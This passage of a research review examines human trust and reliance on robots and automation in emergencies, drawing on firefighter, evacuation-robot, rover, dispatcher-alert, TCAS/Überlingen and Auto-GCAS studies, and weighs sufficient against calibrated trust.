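Time pressure was only part of why the officers settled. Klein and colleagues rated the urgency of each decision. Excluding a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week, officers relied on recognition in 33 of the 40 decisions for which they may have had minutes to spare, 47 of the 55 where they were about to lose control of the fire, and 35 of the 37 where someone's life was at risk. Urgency made recognition somewhat more common, but officers usually relied on it even without that pressure. At the pumping station, which was beyond their experience, they relied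 on recognition for only 10 of 22 decisions.

Experience also helped officers notice when they had misread a situation. One led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and was oddly quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He knew how heat, sound and water normally go together in a burning house. Working with an unfamiliar robot is in some ways more like the pumping station case than an ordinary house fire. A firefighter who has never seen a gas sensor fail has no such pattern to compare its readings with.

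The percentages are rough. Officers often couldn't name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one, even if only a novice might consider it. Counting these moments as decisions makes officers appear to compare options less often than they would under a stricter definition. The officers also gave their accounts from memory, and the researchers did not formally test whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way.

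### Following a robot that has already failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building during a staged fire. The robot first guided each volunteer to a meeting room, taking a roundabout route for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing them towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come.

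The researchers observed reliance, though the title calls it overtrust. The volunteers weren't forced to rely on the robot, because they knew another way out. They may have trusted its directions, assumed that a university wouldn't let its robot lead them into danger, or suspected that the fire was staged.

Virtual evacuations gave a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants recruited online had to find their way out of two simulated mazes under time pressure. Before each maze, they chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

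In the first experiment, 106 people stood to lose a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, 129 people had 60 seconds to leave a building and "survive". The table shows how many used the robot at first, and how many of those used it again in the second maze.

| | Bonus at stake | "Survival" at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
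| Chose it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Fall in reported trust after bad guidance | 53% | 53% |

A single failure reduced trust equally in both experiments, but people were more willing to keep using a bad robot when only money was at stake. In the bonus experiment, 42 people kept using it, and 20 of them did not report trusting it. Twelve of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason for continuing. This is unusually direct evidence that people can rely on a machine without trusting it.

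Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the smoke-filled corridor and the "survival" maze. All 13 volunteers in the corridor who had seen the robot perform badly still followed it. If each had been as likely to refuse as to follow, that would happen only about once in 8,000 repetitions of the experiment.

The two designs differed in several ways that might explain it:

- **What the robot had failed at.** In the maze, it failed at finding the exit, which was also its next job. In the building, it had been slow to find a meeting room, and a volunteer could reasonably think that it might still know the fire exits.
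- **What the failure had cost.** A bad guide in the maze could cost participants their bonus or their simulated life. In the building, it cost them a short detour.
- **How people chose.** Maze participants decided before the clock started, after reading that about half of people got out without a robot. The volunteers in the corridor met smoke, an alarm and a robot that was already giving directions.

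The last difference matters most for satisficing under time pressure. People who can decide before an emergency have time to remember the robot's mistakes, whereas people already in one may take the first way out they are offered, like Klein's commanders but without their experience. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, because the researchers did not vary these features one at a time. They also did not record whether anyone checked the robot's guidance by looking for an exit sign before following it.

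The virtual setting might also have affected the results, but *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) cites work by Atkinson and Clark which found that people's behaviour carries over to virtual environments. The two maze experiments also gave different results in the same virtual setting, although the second changed both the robot's appearance and the incentive.

More staged fires would help, but *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) reports that it is difficult to make a sham emergency convincing without endangering participants or failing an ethics review. Its researchers were therefore building a virtual-reality version in which people first meet a physical robot. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), a summary of a talk, Wagner says that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they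 should not. The corridor experiment supports the claim about reliance, but the maze experiments cast doubt on how general it is, because about half of the people whose "survival" was at stake abandoned a robot after one failure.

### Two rovers stop answering

The HuRST project's experiment in Bristol tested what happens when robots stop cooperating. Milivojevic and colleagues recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant imagined being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, with help from two small wheeled rovers. The search area covered about 200 square metres of a former department store. Two experimenters drove the rovers by remote control, but no participant said they suspected this.

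Participants used a tablet to scan ten printed codes that stood for gas valves. Five valves were safe and earned one point each. The other five were damaged, and participants had to call a rover and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. Each joint scan earned five points. For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding for three minutes, starting three minutes into the search. The tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem, and then an "unavailable" message whenever a participant called a rover. All participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the search and gave an interview at the end.

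After the search, trust averaged 60.5 per cent among people who had lost contact with the rovers and 81.1 per cent among those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Those who lost contact had started at 73.3 per cent, but their drop of about 13 points was not statistically significant, as Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a further analysis of the same experiment.

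The main statistical test was a poor choice for detecting such a drop. It treated the 44 ratings as if they came from four separate groups of people, but 22 people had each given two. If 11 people start with very different levels of trust and each loses exactly five points, the two sets of scores will overlap so much that a test for separate groups may miss the drop. Comparing each person's two ratings would reveal it. The comparison between the two conditions after the search is less of a problem because those ratings came from different people.

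Milivojevic and colleagues compared how ratings changed on two extra questions: whether the robots had integrity and whether they acted as part of the team. Both ratings worsened significantly more among people who lost contact. Each condition had only 11 people, so any estimate of the loss of trust is imprecise.

The interruption also led people to send the rovers more messages, about 35 on average compared with 12 for those who didn't lose contact. Participants decided when to finish, and the interrupted searches lasted longer (8 minutes 28 seconds on average, against 6 minutes 15 seconds), which gave them more time to send messages. But they also sent messages at roughly twice the rate, 4.2 a minute against 2.0. However, people may call repeatedly just because they want an answer, so the messages are weak evidence of either checking or lower trust.

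Lower trust did not noticeably reduce cooperation. People completed an average of 4.4 joint scans with the interruption and 4.9 without it, and the difference was not significant. This is only weak evidence that trust of 60.5 per cent was sufficient for the task, because participants needed a rover to complete a joint scan and may have used one whatever they thought of it. The experiment also had no trust threshold to compare that figure with, and participants were under little time pressure because they had no deadline.

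In the interviews, participants explained the rovers' silence very differently. Some thought the rovers were busy with something more important, while others found them rude or selfish. One participant first suspected a signal fault and began to question the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. Another would return only to "half trust" once the rovers were answering, because they might cut out again. That participant seems to have been willing to carry on with less trust than before, which is roughly what the team target allows. Another was unsure about giving technology "trust" at all, but was happy to rely on it.

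Fourteen of the 22 people said they chose between the rovers mainly by which was closer. Most began their search anticlockwise, the same direction as the blue rover, and did more joint scans with it than with the red one. Some also thought one rover was faster, although the two were practically identical. A system that inferred trust from how often people called each rover could therefore have been measuring distance instead.

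Webb and colleagues also looked for a less obvious sign of trust in how people moved. Ultrasound beacons on the rovers and on each participant's hard hat recorded their positions, and the researchers calculated how closely the person's changes in speed matched a rover's when the two were within two metres of each other. Among people who had lost contact, those whose movements became less synchronised with the blue rover also tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red rover was weaker and not significant, and neither correlation was significant among people who had not lost contact.

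This result is worth following up, but it does not yet establish movement as a measure of trust. The analysis covered only ten people in each condition and produced four correlations. If movement were unrelated to trust and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one reaching the usual 5 per cent significance level. Webb and colleagues also point out that people may find it hard to move in step with a robot again after a three-minute break, whether or not they trust it.

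### When a robot explains its refusal

A robot may also refuse a call for help because it has something more urgent to do. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to help with a fire, and it refused. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. The robot had to do this in both versions of the game, and it came to help 30 seconds later.

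Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust. Average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without it and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end, players who received the explanation had regained nearly all of the trust they lost, averaging 7.89, while the others had regained about half, averaging 6.21. The difference in final trust was significant.

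A longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game gives less support to the explanation. Scores fell by almost the same amount without it (6.35 points) as with it (5.79 points), although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.047 and 0.090, on either side of the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so this is not good evidence that the explanation made a difference. As in Bristol, the tests also treated repeated ratings from the same people as if they came from separate groups.

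The two messages differed in more than whether they gave an explanation. "I'm busy" is curt, while rescuing someone is an admirable reason to be late. A third group could have received a polite refusal with no reason, or a dull reason such as a low battery. False explanations would also be worth testing, because players couldn't see what the robot was doing, and the same message from an idle robot might have restored their trust just as well.

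Webb and colleagues think returning to a "good enough" level of trust is a realistic aim for teams and may avoid overtrust. Their game did not establish what that level was. Players needed the robot for some fires, so they had to keep working with it even when their trust was lowest. The researchers suggest letting people choose whether to work with the robot, and propose satisficing trust under time pressure as a subject for future work.

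Studying the idea in a real emergency would require a different measure of trust. In their 2026 chapter, Webb and Hunt reject pop-up questions during high-risk missions because users would not welcome them. They propose using movement, physiological signals and communication patterns instead. They also plan experiments in which people choose whether to delegate a task to the robot or do it themselves, which would measure reliance more clearly than the number of calls to a rover.

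### Cardiac-arrest alerts for dispatchers

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen. A machine-learning program analysed emergency calls as they came in and flagged possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and followed the usual procedure without an alert for the rest.

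The program flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. On its own, the program detected a larger share of arrests than unaided dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

The result was disappointing at least partly because the alerts had little room to help. Dispatchers who didn't see them missed only 32 of the cardiac arrests that the program had flagged. Dispatchers who did see them still missed 22, and these are the cases where too little trust in the program is most likely to have mattered. The trial could also have failed to detect a small but real improvement.

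Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest. If a dispatcher knew nothing else about a call and had to treat it as either an arrest or something less serious, following the alert would make sense only if missing an arrest were more than seven times as harmful as a false alarm. It may well be, since a patient in cardiac arrest can die within minutes. But a dispatcher who has just heard that the patient is talking has much more information than the alert provides, and can reasonably set it aside.

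The trial measured whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, not whether they trusted the program. Its results may therefore be evidence of too little reliance, but not of undertrust. A dispatcher may have believed an alert but been unable to get a clear answer from a panicking caller, or may have recognised the arrest before the alert appeared. Recordings of the calls could help separate these cases. A dispatcher who asked again about the patient's breathing after an alert would be checking the alert, and the caller's answer would show whether the dispatcher had good reason to stop checking.

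## Evidence from aviation

A dispatcher who doubts an alert can ask the caller another question, but an airline pilot on course to hit another aircraft may have only 15 seconds left. Regulators, manufacturers and training departments therefore do most of the assessment of the warning system before the flight. Most of the data concern pilots' reliance on warnings rather than their trust in them, because radar can record whether an aircraft climbed but not what its pilot thought of the warning.

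### From traffic alert to escape manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when pilots and controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. It tracks other aircraft through their transponders, which transmit identity and altitude by radio, and estimates the seconds left until the closest approach.

The first warning is a traffic advisory, which comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the display marks the other aircraft in amber. The pilots look for it and prepare, but must not manoeuvre yet.

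If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This instructs the crew to make an escape manoeuvre, such as climbing, descending or levelling off. The times are shorter at low altitude, according to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains that the manoeuvre is always vertical because the system's horizontal data are too noisy. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

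The pilot should respond to the advisory within 5 seconds, accelerating up or down at 0.25 g. Michalski and Drozdowski calculate in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) that an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS reassesses the conflict every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. When the danger has passed, it announces "Clear of conflict".

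On this timetable, checking a warning before responding greatly reduces how far the aircraft can move in time. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft moves 25 feet every second. A pilot who responds on schedule to a 15-second warning will move about 210 feet from the original path by the closest approach. If she first spends another 5 seconds looking for the other aircraft, she will move only about 85 feet.

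### Why the advisory outranks the controller

Pilots must follow the controller's instructions until TCAS, a type of airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), issues a resolution advisory, according to an ACAS II Bulletin. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* then requires them to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

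One reason is that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar, as SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) explains. The controller also may not know about an advisory until a crew reports it, as another ACAS II Bulletin points out, and so may contradict it.

A pilot who simply obeys this rule isn't satisficing, because she hasn't set a standard for TCAS and looked for evidence that the system meets it. If she trusts the advisory, her trust probably rests on the institutions that certified the equipment, wrote the rule and trained her. She may also follow the advisory without trusting it, simply because the law requires her to.

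Institutions may also satisfice. A regulator can set a safety standard, test equipment until it meets the standard and then stop. Like the fire service's depot, it can do this while nobody is in danger. The pilot then only has to judge whether the manoeuvre would endanger her aircraft.

### Two crews over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

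| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | Advisory to descend | Advisory to climb, as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | Crew starts to descend | |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller | |
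| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no duties on that flight said TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor, whom the BFU considered to be in command, replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Three seconds later, after the controller repeated the instruction, he pushed it forward again.

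This crew spent more than a minute and a half using the TCAS display to locate the Boeing, but did not rely on the system to choose their manoeuvre. Their choice therefore does not show that they distrusted TCAS in general. The controller had also spoken first, so the pilot was already acting on the instruction to descend when the advisory came. Following the advisory would have meant abandoning a manoeuvre already begun.

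The crew had one clue that the controller's information was wrong. He told them the traffic was at their "2 o'clock", ahead and to the right, but the copilot placed it on the left. Someone still deciding whether to trust the controller might have taken this mismatch as a reason not to. It could also have suggested a second aircraft that nobody had spotted, and the crew had less than half a minute to work out which explanation was right.

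The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also found institutional causes. For years, the air navigation company had tolerated only one controller working during quiet periods at night. The international and national rules on TCAS, and the manufacturer's and operators' procedures, were incomplete, inconsistent and in places contradictory. A crew that left the judgement to its institutions could therefore have received conflicting answers.

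The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory, which was dangerous because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Had the Boeing stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. A pilot can't tell how safe it is to follow an advisory from the equipment's record alone, because the outcome also depends on what the other crew does. This is a strong argument for a common rule. If each crew followed TCAS only when they trusted it enough, two crews with different thresholds could respond as the crews did over Überlingen, with one following its advisory and the other not.

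### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured compliance using 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the radar messages omitted the required speeds.

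They scored the rest in two ways. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. Pilots had correctly followed 38 per cent of advisories after 8 seconds and, among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55 per cent after 12 seconds. Method B allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration. Under this method, pilots had responded correctly to 55 per cent of advisories after 8 seconds and 54 per cent after 12. In roughly another 30 per cent, they responded in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly.

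Methods A and B can classify the same response differently. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises her to level off. If she takes the permitted 5 seconds to react and then slows the climb at the expected rate, she will still be climbing at about 1,550 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method B counts this as a correct response, but Method A doesn't. Level-off advisories made up 65 per cent of the total, so the choice of method matters a good deal. Method A classed 34 per cent of all responses at 8 seconds as going the wrong way, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect this is too many.

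Under both methods, pilots responded correctly to no more than 33 per cent of advisories to climb or descend, whether the researchers checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, although there were only about 30 of these.

TCAS is still useful despite these figures. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that it reduces the risk of mid-air collisions by a factor of about five, and they expect better compliance to reduce the risk further. In most encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, and even a weak response in the right direction adds some distance between the aircraft.

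Other studies have produced very different rates. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL finding that about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. An older radar study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* found that pilots partially complied in 64 per cent of cases and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots in a simulator complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. These last two figures describe the same pilots, so differences between studies' rates are not a sound basis for inferring that compliance has risen or fallen.

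The measurements may become more consistent. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B measures to its flight-data service in 2025. Data recorded on board would also help settle which method is fairer to pilots.

### Reasons for departing from an advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots departed from advisories. Other sources offer several reasons, and only some of them involve distrust.

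Some pilots check an advisory by looking out of the window. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in a safety bulletin that crews may interpret their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they can see. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL advises crews to follow the advisory even with an aircraft in sight, because it may be the wrong aircraft. Visual checks can't explain every failure to follow an advisory, however, because Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance with climb advisories was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to spot each other.

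Pilots may also hesitate to leave their assigned altitude, or fear that the authorities will question them afterwards. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an FAA circular that gives both reasons and warns that a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes on responsibility itself. A pilot who worries about an inquiry may still have full confidence in TCAS.

False alarms are a better reason for distrust. In an experiment with student pilots, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that as a traffic display gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and performed better on a tracking task that resembled flying. Ignoring poor alerts may have left them more attention for the tracking task. Ignoring alerts could be sensible when a display is unreliable, but the habit is dangerous when an alert is real.

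A pilot may also trust the advisory but misunderstand it. Learmount describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was climbing when TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed". He climbed much faster, which EUROCONTROL cited as an incorrect response that nearly caused a collision. An analyst with only radar data could not tell this pilot from one who had deliberately gone against the advisory.

Training can address misunderstandings, and Pritchett and Fleming reported that their training programme was effective. But SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained only about 30 per cent of the time for the rarer advisories, in which one aircraft must cross the other's altitude. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. If a regulator assumes that crews will react within 5 seconds, safety depends on crews having been trained to do so.

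### A false engine fire

In cockpit experiments on automation bias, the tendency to use an aid in place of other information, pilots have made the opposite mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the engine monitoring system gave a false fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut an engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could show whether an engine was burning.

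This decision allowed more time for checking than a TCAS advisory does. Looking at five instruments takes a few seconds, and shutting down a healthy engine does some harm, even on an aircraft with several. Pilots may have thought a real fire so much worse than an unnecessary shutdown that they preferred to act at once. Another possibility, raised in *Aviation Today*, is that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself more than he trusts the computer. Gao and Lee's model would predict the same reliance in both cases, because it bases reliance on the difference between trust and self-confidence.

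*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Pilots could miss a problem because the automation gave no warning (an omission error) or act on an incorrect automated message despite other evidence (a commission error). The study varied how accountable pilots were for their performance but not how much time pressure they faced, so the results can't show whether haste makes pilots settle for an automated message sooner.

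The accountability conditions made no significant difference. But when Mosier and colleagues looked at the data again, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling responsible may lead pilots to check more. It is equally possible that conscientious pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable, which would explain why the experimental manipulation had no significant effect.

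Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot might honestly report that a second instrument had confirmed the fire when it had shown nothing unusual. This would sound like satisficing, because the pilot would seem to have set a standard and checked that it was met, even though no evidence had confirmed the fire.

### Leaving the system on

Designers can reduce the need for a quick response by having automation carry out the manoeuvre. Airbus offers functions that help crews follow TCAS advisories through the autopilot or guidance on their flight displays. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

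The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) can take control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground and fly it clear. The pilot's main choice, whether to leave the system on, comes earlier. A pilot who leaves it on is relying on it, even on the many flights when it does not intervene.

According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), the system had been in development since at least 1983 and at first met "fierce resistance" from pilots. The presentation credits their later trust to interviews and surveys of pilots, publicity, repeated redesign and features that made the system's behaviour transparent. It also lists four confirmed "saves", in slides that the US Air Force cleared in 2017. The saves are good evidence that the system can prevent crashes, but they don't show how often it might interfere with a safe manoeuvre.

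A hypothetical example shows why individual pilots can't easily judge Auto-GCAS from their own experience. Suppose the system prevents a crash once in 100,000 flights and intervenes unnecessarily once in 10,000. About 80 per cent of pilots who fly 2,000 times will never see it act. Over a million flights, an air force could expect about 10 saves and 100 unnecessary interventions. That gives the air force enough evidence to set a sensible standard, but most of its pilots must rely on the air force's judgement, colleagues' stories or their own view of the designers.

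In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) used semi-structured interviews to study F-16 pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS during the first year of a field study. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base describes a four-year plan to follow how that trust develops in service and to document pilots' experiences and concerns.

The interviews concern trust, not reliance, which would have to be measured from a record of when pilots switched the system off. Identifying a pilot's individual stopping rule would require knowing what evidence that pilot had wanted before accepting the system. A pilot who left the system on because the squadron expected it would have delegated the judgement or simply complied.

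### AI assistants in cockpits and control rooms

Institutions have to keep checking equipment after they approve it, because the conditions in which it works can change. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that the design of TCAS depends on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that were appropriate in the 1990s, but conditions have since changed. Engineers have also found it difficult to reduce nuisance alerts without making the system less safe. Pilots who trust a system because it is certified usually have no way of knowing that the assumptions behind the certificate are out of date. Reports from pilots and manufacturers can help, and the FAA's *AC 90-120* (2024) includes a chapter on them.

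Newer research focuses more on how trust changes during use. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed over 200 hours of test flights, from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They applied existing models of trust to describe how trust and trust thresholds vary with circumstances. This comes closer to the team target than a fixed rule for TCAS does. But the flights were normal operations, and applying a model to them does not test whether crews in danger lower their thresholds.

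Companies are developing AI assistants for more ordinary cockpit work too. EASA describes discussions of two European projects, Collins's JARVIS and Honeywell's DARWIN. DARWIN aims to reduce workload and support collaboration. EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* presents a 2024–2025 survey of aviation professionals. A survey can measure what professionals would accept, but not whether they would check an assistant's advice during a busy approach.

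*AIRHILT* (2025) presents a testbed for an assistant that would warn pilots and controllers of possible conflicts before TCAS has to intervene. The assistant would combine camera images, radio conversations and surveillance data. One motive is that TCAS is designed not to issue resolution advisories at low altitude, so it can't resolve a conflict on a runway. At Überlingen, an assistant with access to the radio and the TCAS advisories could in principle have detected that the Tupolev's crew had acknowledged an instruction to descend while their advisory was to climb.

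Earlier warnings would also return some of the judgement to individuals. If an assistant flagged a conflict two minutes ahead, a controller would have time to examine the radar or question a pilot, and would have to decide when the warning was good enough to act on. For the last seconds, *AIRHILT* keeps the rule that TCAS advisories take precedence over controllers. An assistant that could still give advice in those seconds would need a place in that order of precedence, because a crew with three conflicting instructions would be worse off than the crew over Überlingen, which had two.

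## Should teams aim for sufficient or calibrated trust?

A regulator can order pilots to follow a TCAS advisory, so they don't have to judge the equipment in the last seconds before a possible collision. A fire crew with an unfamiliar robot has no such order. It could aim for enough trust to proceed with the search, or for trust that matches what the robot can do.

### The case for sufficiency

The argument for stopping at sufficient trust has three premises:

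1. The crew can't fully calibrate its trust before the deadline.
2. Its decision depends only on whether its trust passes a threshold.
3. Further assessment delays the mission.

If all of these are true, a crew that has passed its threshold can only lose time by assessing the robot further.

A hypothetical example shows how much time a threshold can save. Suppose the crew will go in if a "clear" report has at least an 85 per cent chance of being right. If the robot is right about 90 per cent of the time, the crew would have to watch it check about 140 similar rooms to estimate its success rate to within five percentage points. Nineteen correct reports in a row would be enough to make the crew reasonably sure that the rate is above 85 per cent, because a robot with a success rate of 85 per cent or lower would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time.

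### The case for calibration

The crew's trust doesn't affect whether the robot's report is correct, so a crew that acts on badly calibrated trust will make avoidable mistakes.

A crew also makes many decisions in one mission, and they don't all have the same threshold for relying on the robot. If the crew knows only that the robot is right more than 85 per cent of the time, it has to reassess the robot when a task requires 95 per cent. A crew that knows the robot is right 98 per cent of the time in dry rooms and 78 per cent in steam can decide whether to rely on it in either condition, whatever the threshold.

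Some evidence suggests that calibration improves team performance. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) cites recent meta-analyses suggesting that people and AI together can outperform either alone, but only when their collaboration is well calibrated and the people understand when and how to rely on the AI. Otherwise, the team can do worse than either alone.

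*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) puts a number on the loss. It counts trust as perfectly calibrated when a person can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and measures the distance from that ideal as

T = | Σ R(o\*, x) − Σ r(o, x) |

Here R(o\*, x) is the reward the team would have earned in situation x with the best possible choice, and r(o, x) is the reward it earned. If a crew follows a robot's reports in ten rooms, earns a point for each correct decision and gets eight right, T is 2. This is a stricter standard than Lee and See's definition of calibration. The crew may know that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time and still lose two points, because it can't tell which two reports are wrong.

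### Do the premises hold?

Partial calibration is worth having and can be quick, even though a crew can't fully calibrate its trust at the door. If the robot's operator says "it's worse in steam", the firefighter can lower her estimate of the robot's reliability in a second or two. Someone at the depot could also have done most of the calibration a month earlier.

Only the threshold matters for a single yes-or-no decision, but crews often have more than two options. A firefighter might go straight in if she thinks the report is at least 95 per cent likely to be right, ask for a second reading if she puts it between 85 and 95, and otherwise stay out. She then needs to know whether her trust has passed 95 per cent as well as whether it has passed 85.

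Variable autonomy adds the question of who should decide. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses teams in which a separate program assigns each prediction to a person or an AI. It studies statistical calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, rather than trust. Even if the person and the AI are both calibrated, the program must be calibrated finely enough to locate where each of them is better. This gets harder as the person becomes more expert, and impossible when she relies on information that the program can't observe. A firefighter who notices that a room is oddly quiet has information of this kind.

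Further assessment delays the mission if everything else has to stop for it, but not necessarily if the robot takes a second reading while the firefighter connects her air supply. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes measuring "Trust Calibration Time", the time and effort a programmer needs to reach an informed judgement about an AI's suggestion. It warns against always minimising this, since a very short time may mean that the programmer has accepted the suggestion without adequate review. Programmers should be quick with low-risk, well-explained changes and slower with uncertain or high-impact ones. The firefighter's decision is both uncertain and high-impact, but unlike most programmers, she can't postpone it.

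The premises therefore give good reason to end the assessment at the door, but they don't show that the crew can ignore the robot's capability when deciding what counts as enough.

### Capability returns

Suppose that sending a firefighter into gas does C units of harm, and keeping her out of a safe room does B units, because the rescue has to wait. If p is the chance that a "clear" report is right, she should go in when

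p > C ÷ (C + B)

With C at 85 and B at 15, she needs p to be above 85 per cent. The crew can work out this threshold without knowing the robot's capability, because it depends only on B and C. But p is the robot's capability in rooms like this one, and a firefighter who misjudges p can still make the wrong decision with a sound threshold.

Sufficient trust still requires some calibration, as a critic could fairly point out, but not much. The crew only has to know which side of 85 per cent the robot falls on, and small errors near that line do little harm. If p is really 84 per cent, going in is worse than staying out by an average of 1 unit. If it is 78 per cent, as in the steamy room, going in is worse by 7. A crew with little time should therefore look for large errors and ignore small ones.

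Another objection is that a minimum doesn't rule out overtrust. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a teammate's successes could lead to overtrust if perceptions aren't calibrated. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), trust in a robot with 30 per cent reliability averaged 73 points, although only 33 per cent of tasks succeeded. In a different scenario, trust fell to 38 points without impairing the team's performance. The first team would have met a minimum of 70, and the second would have been stopped for falling below it. The people in this study were simulated, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions and can't be used to set a minimum for a real crew.

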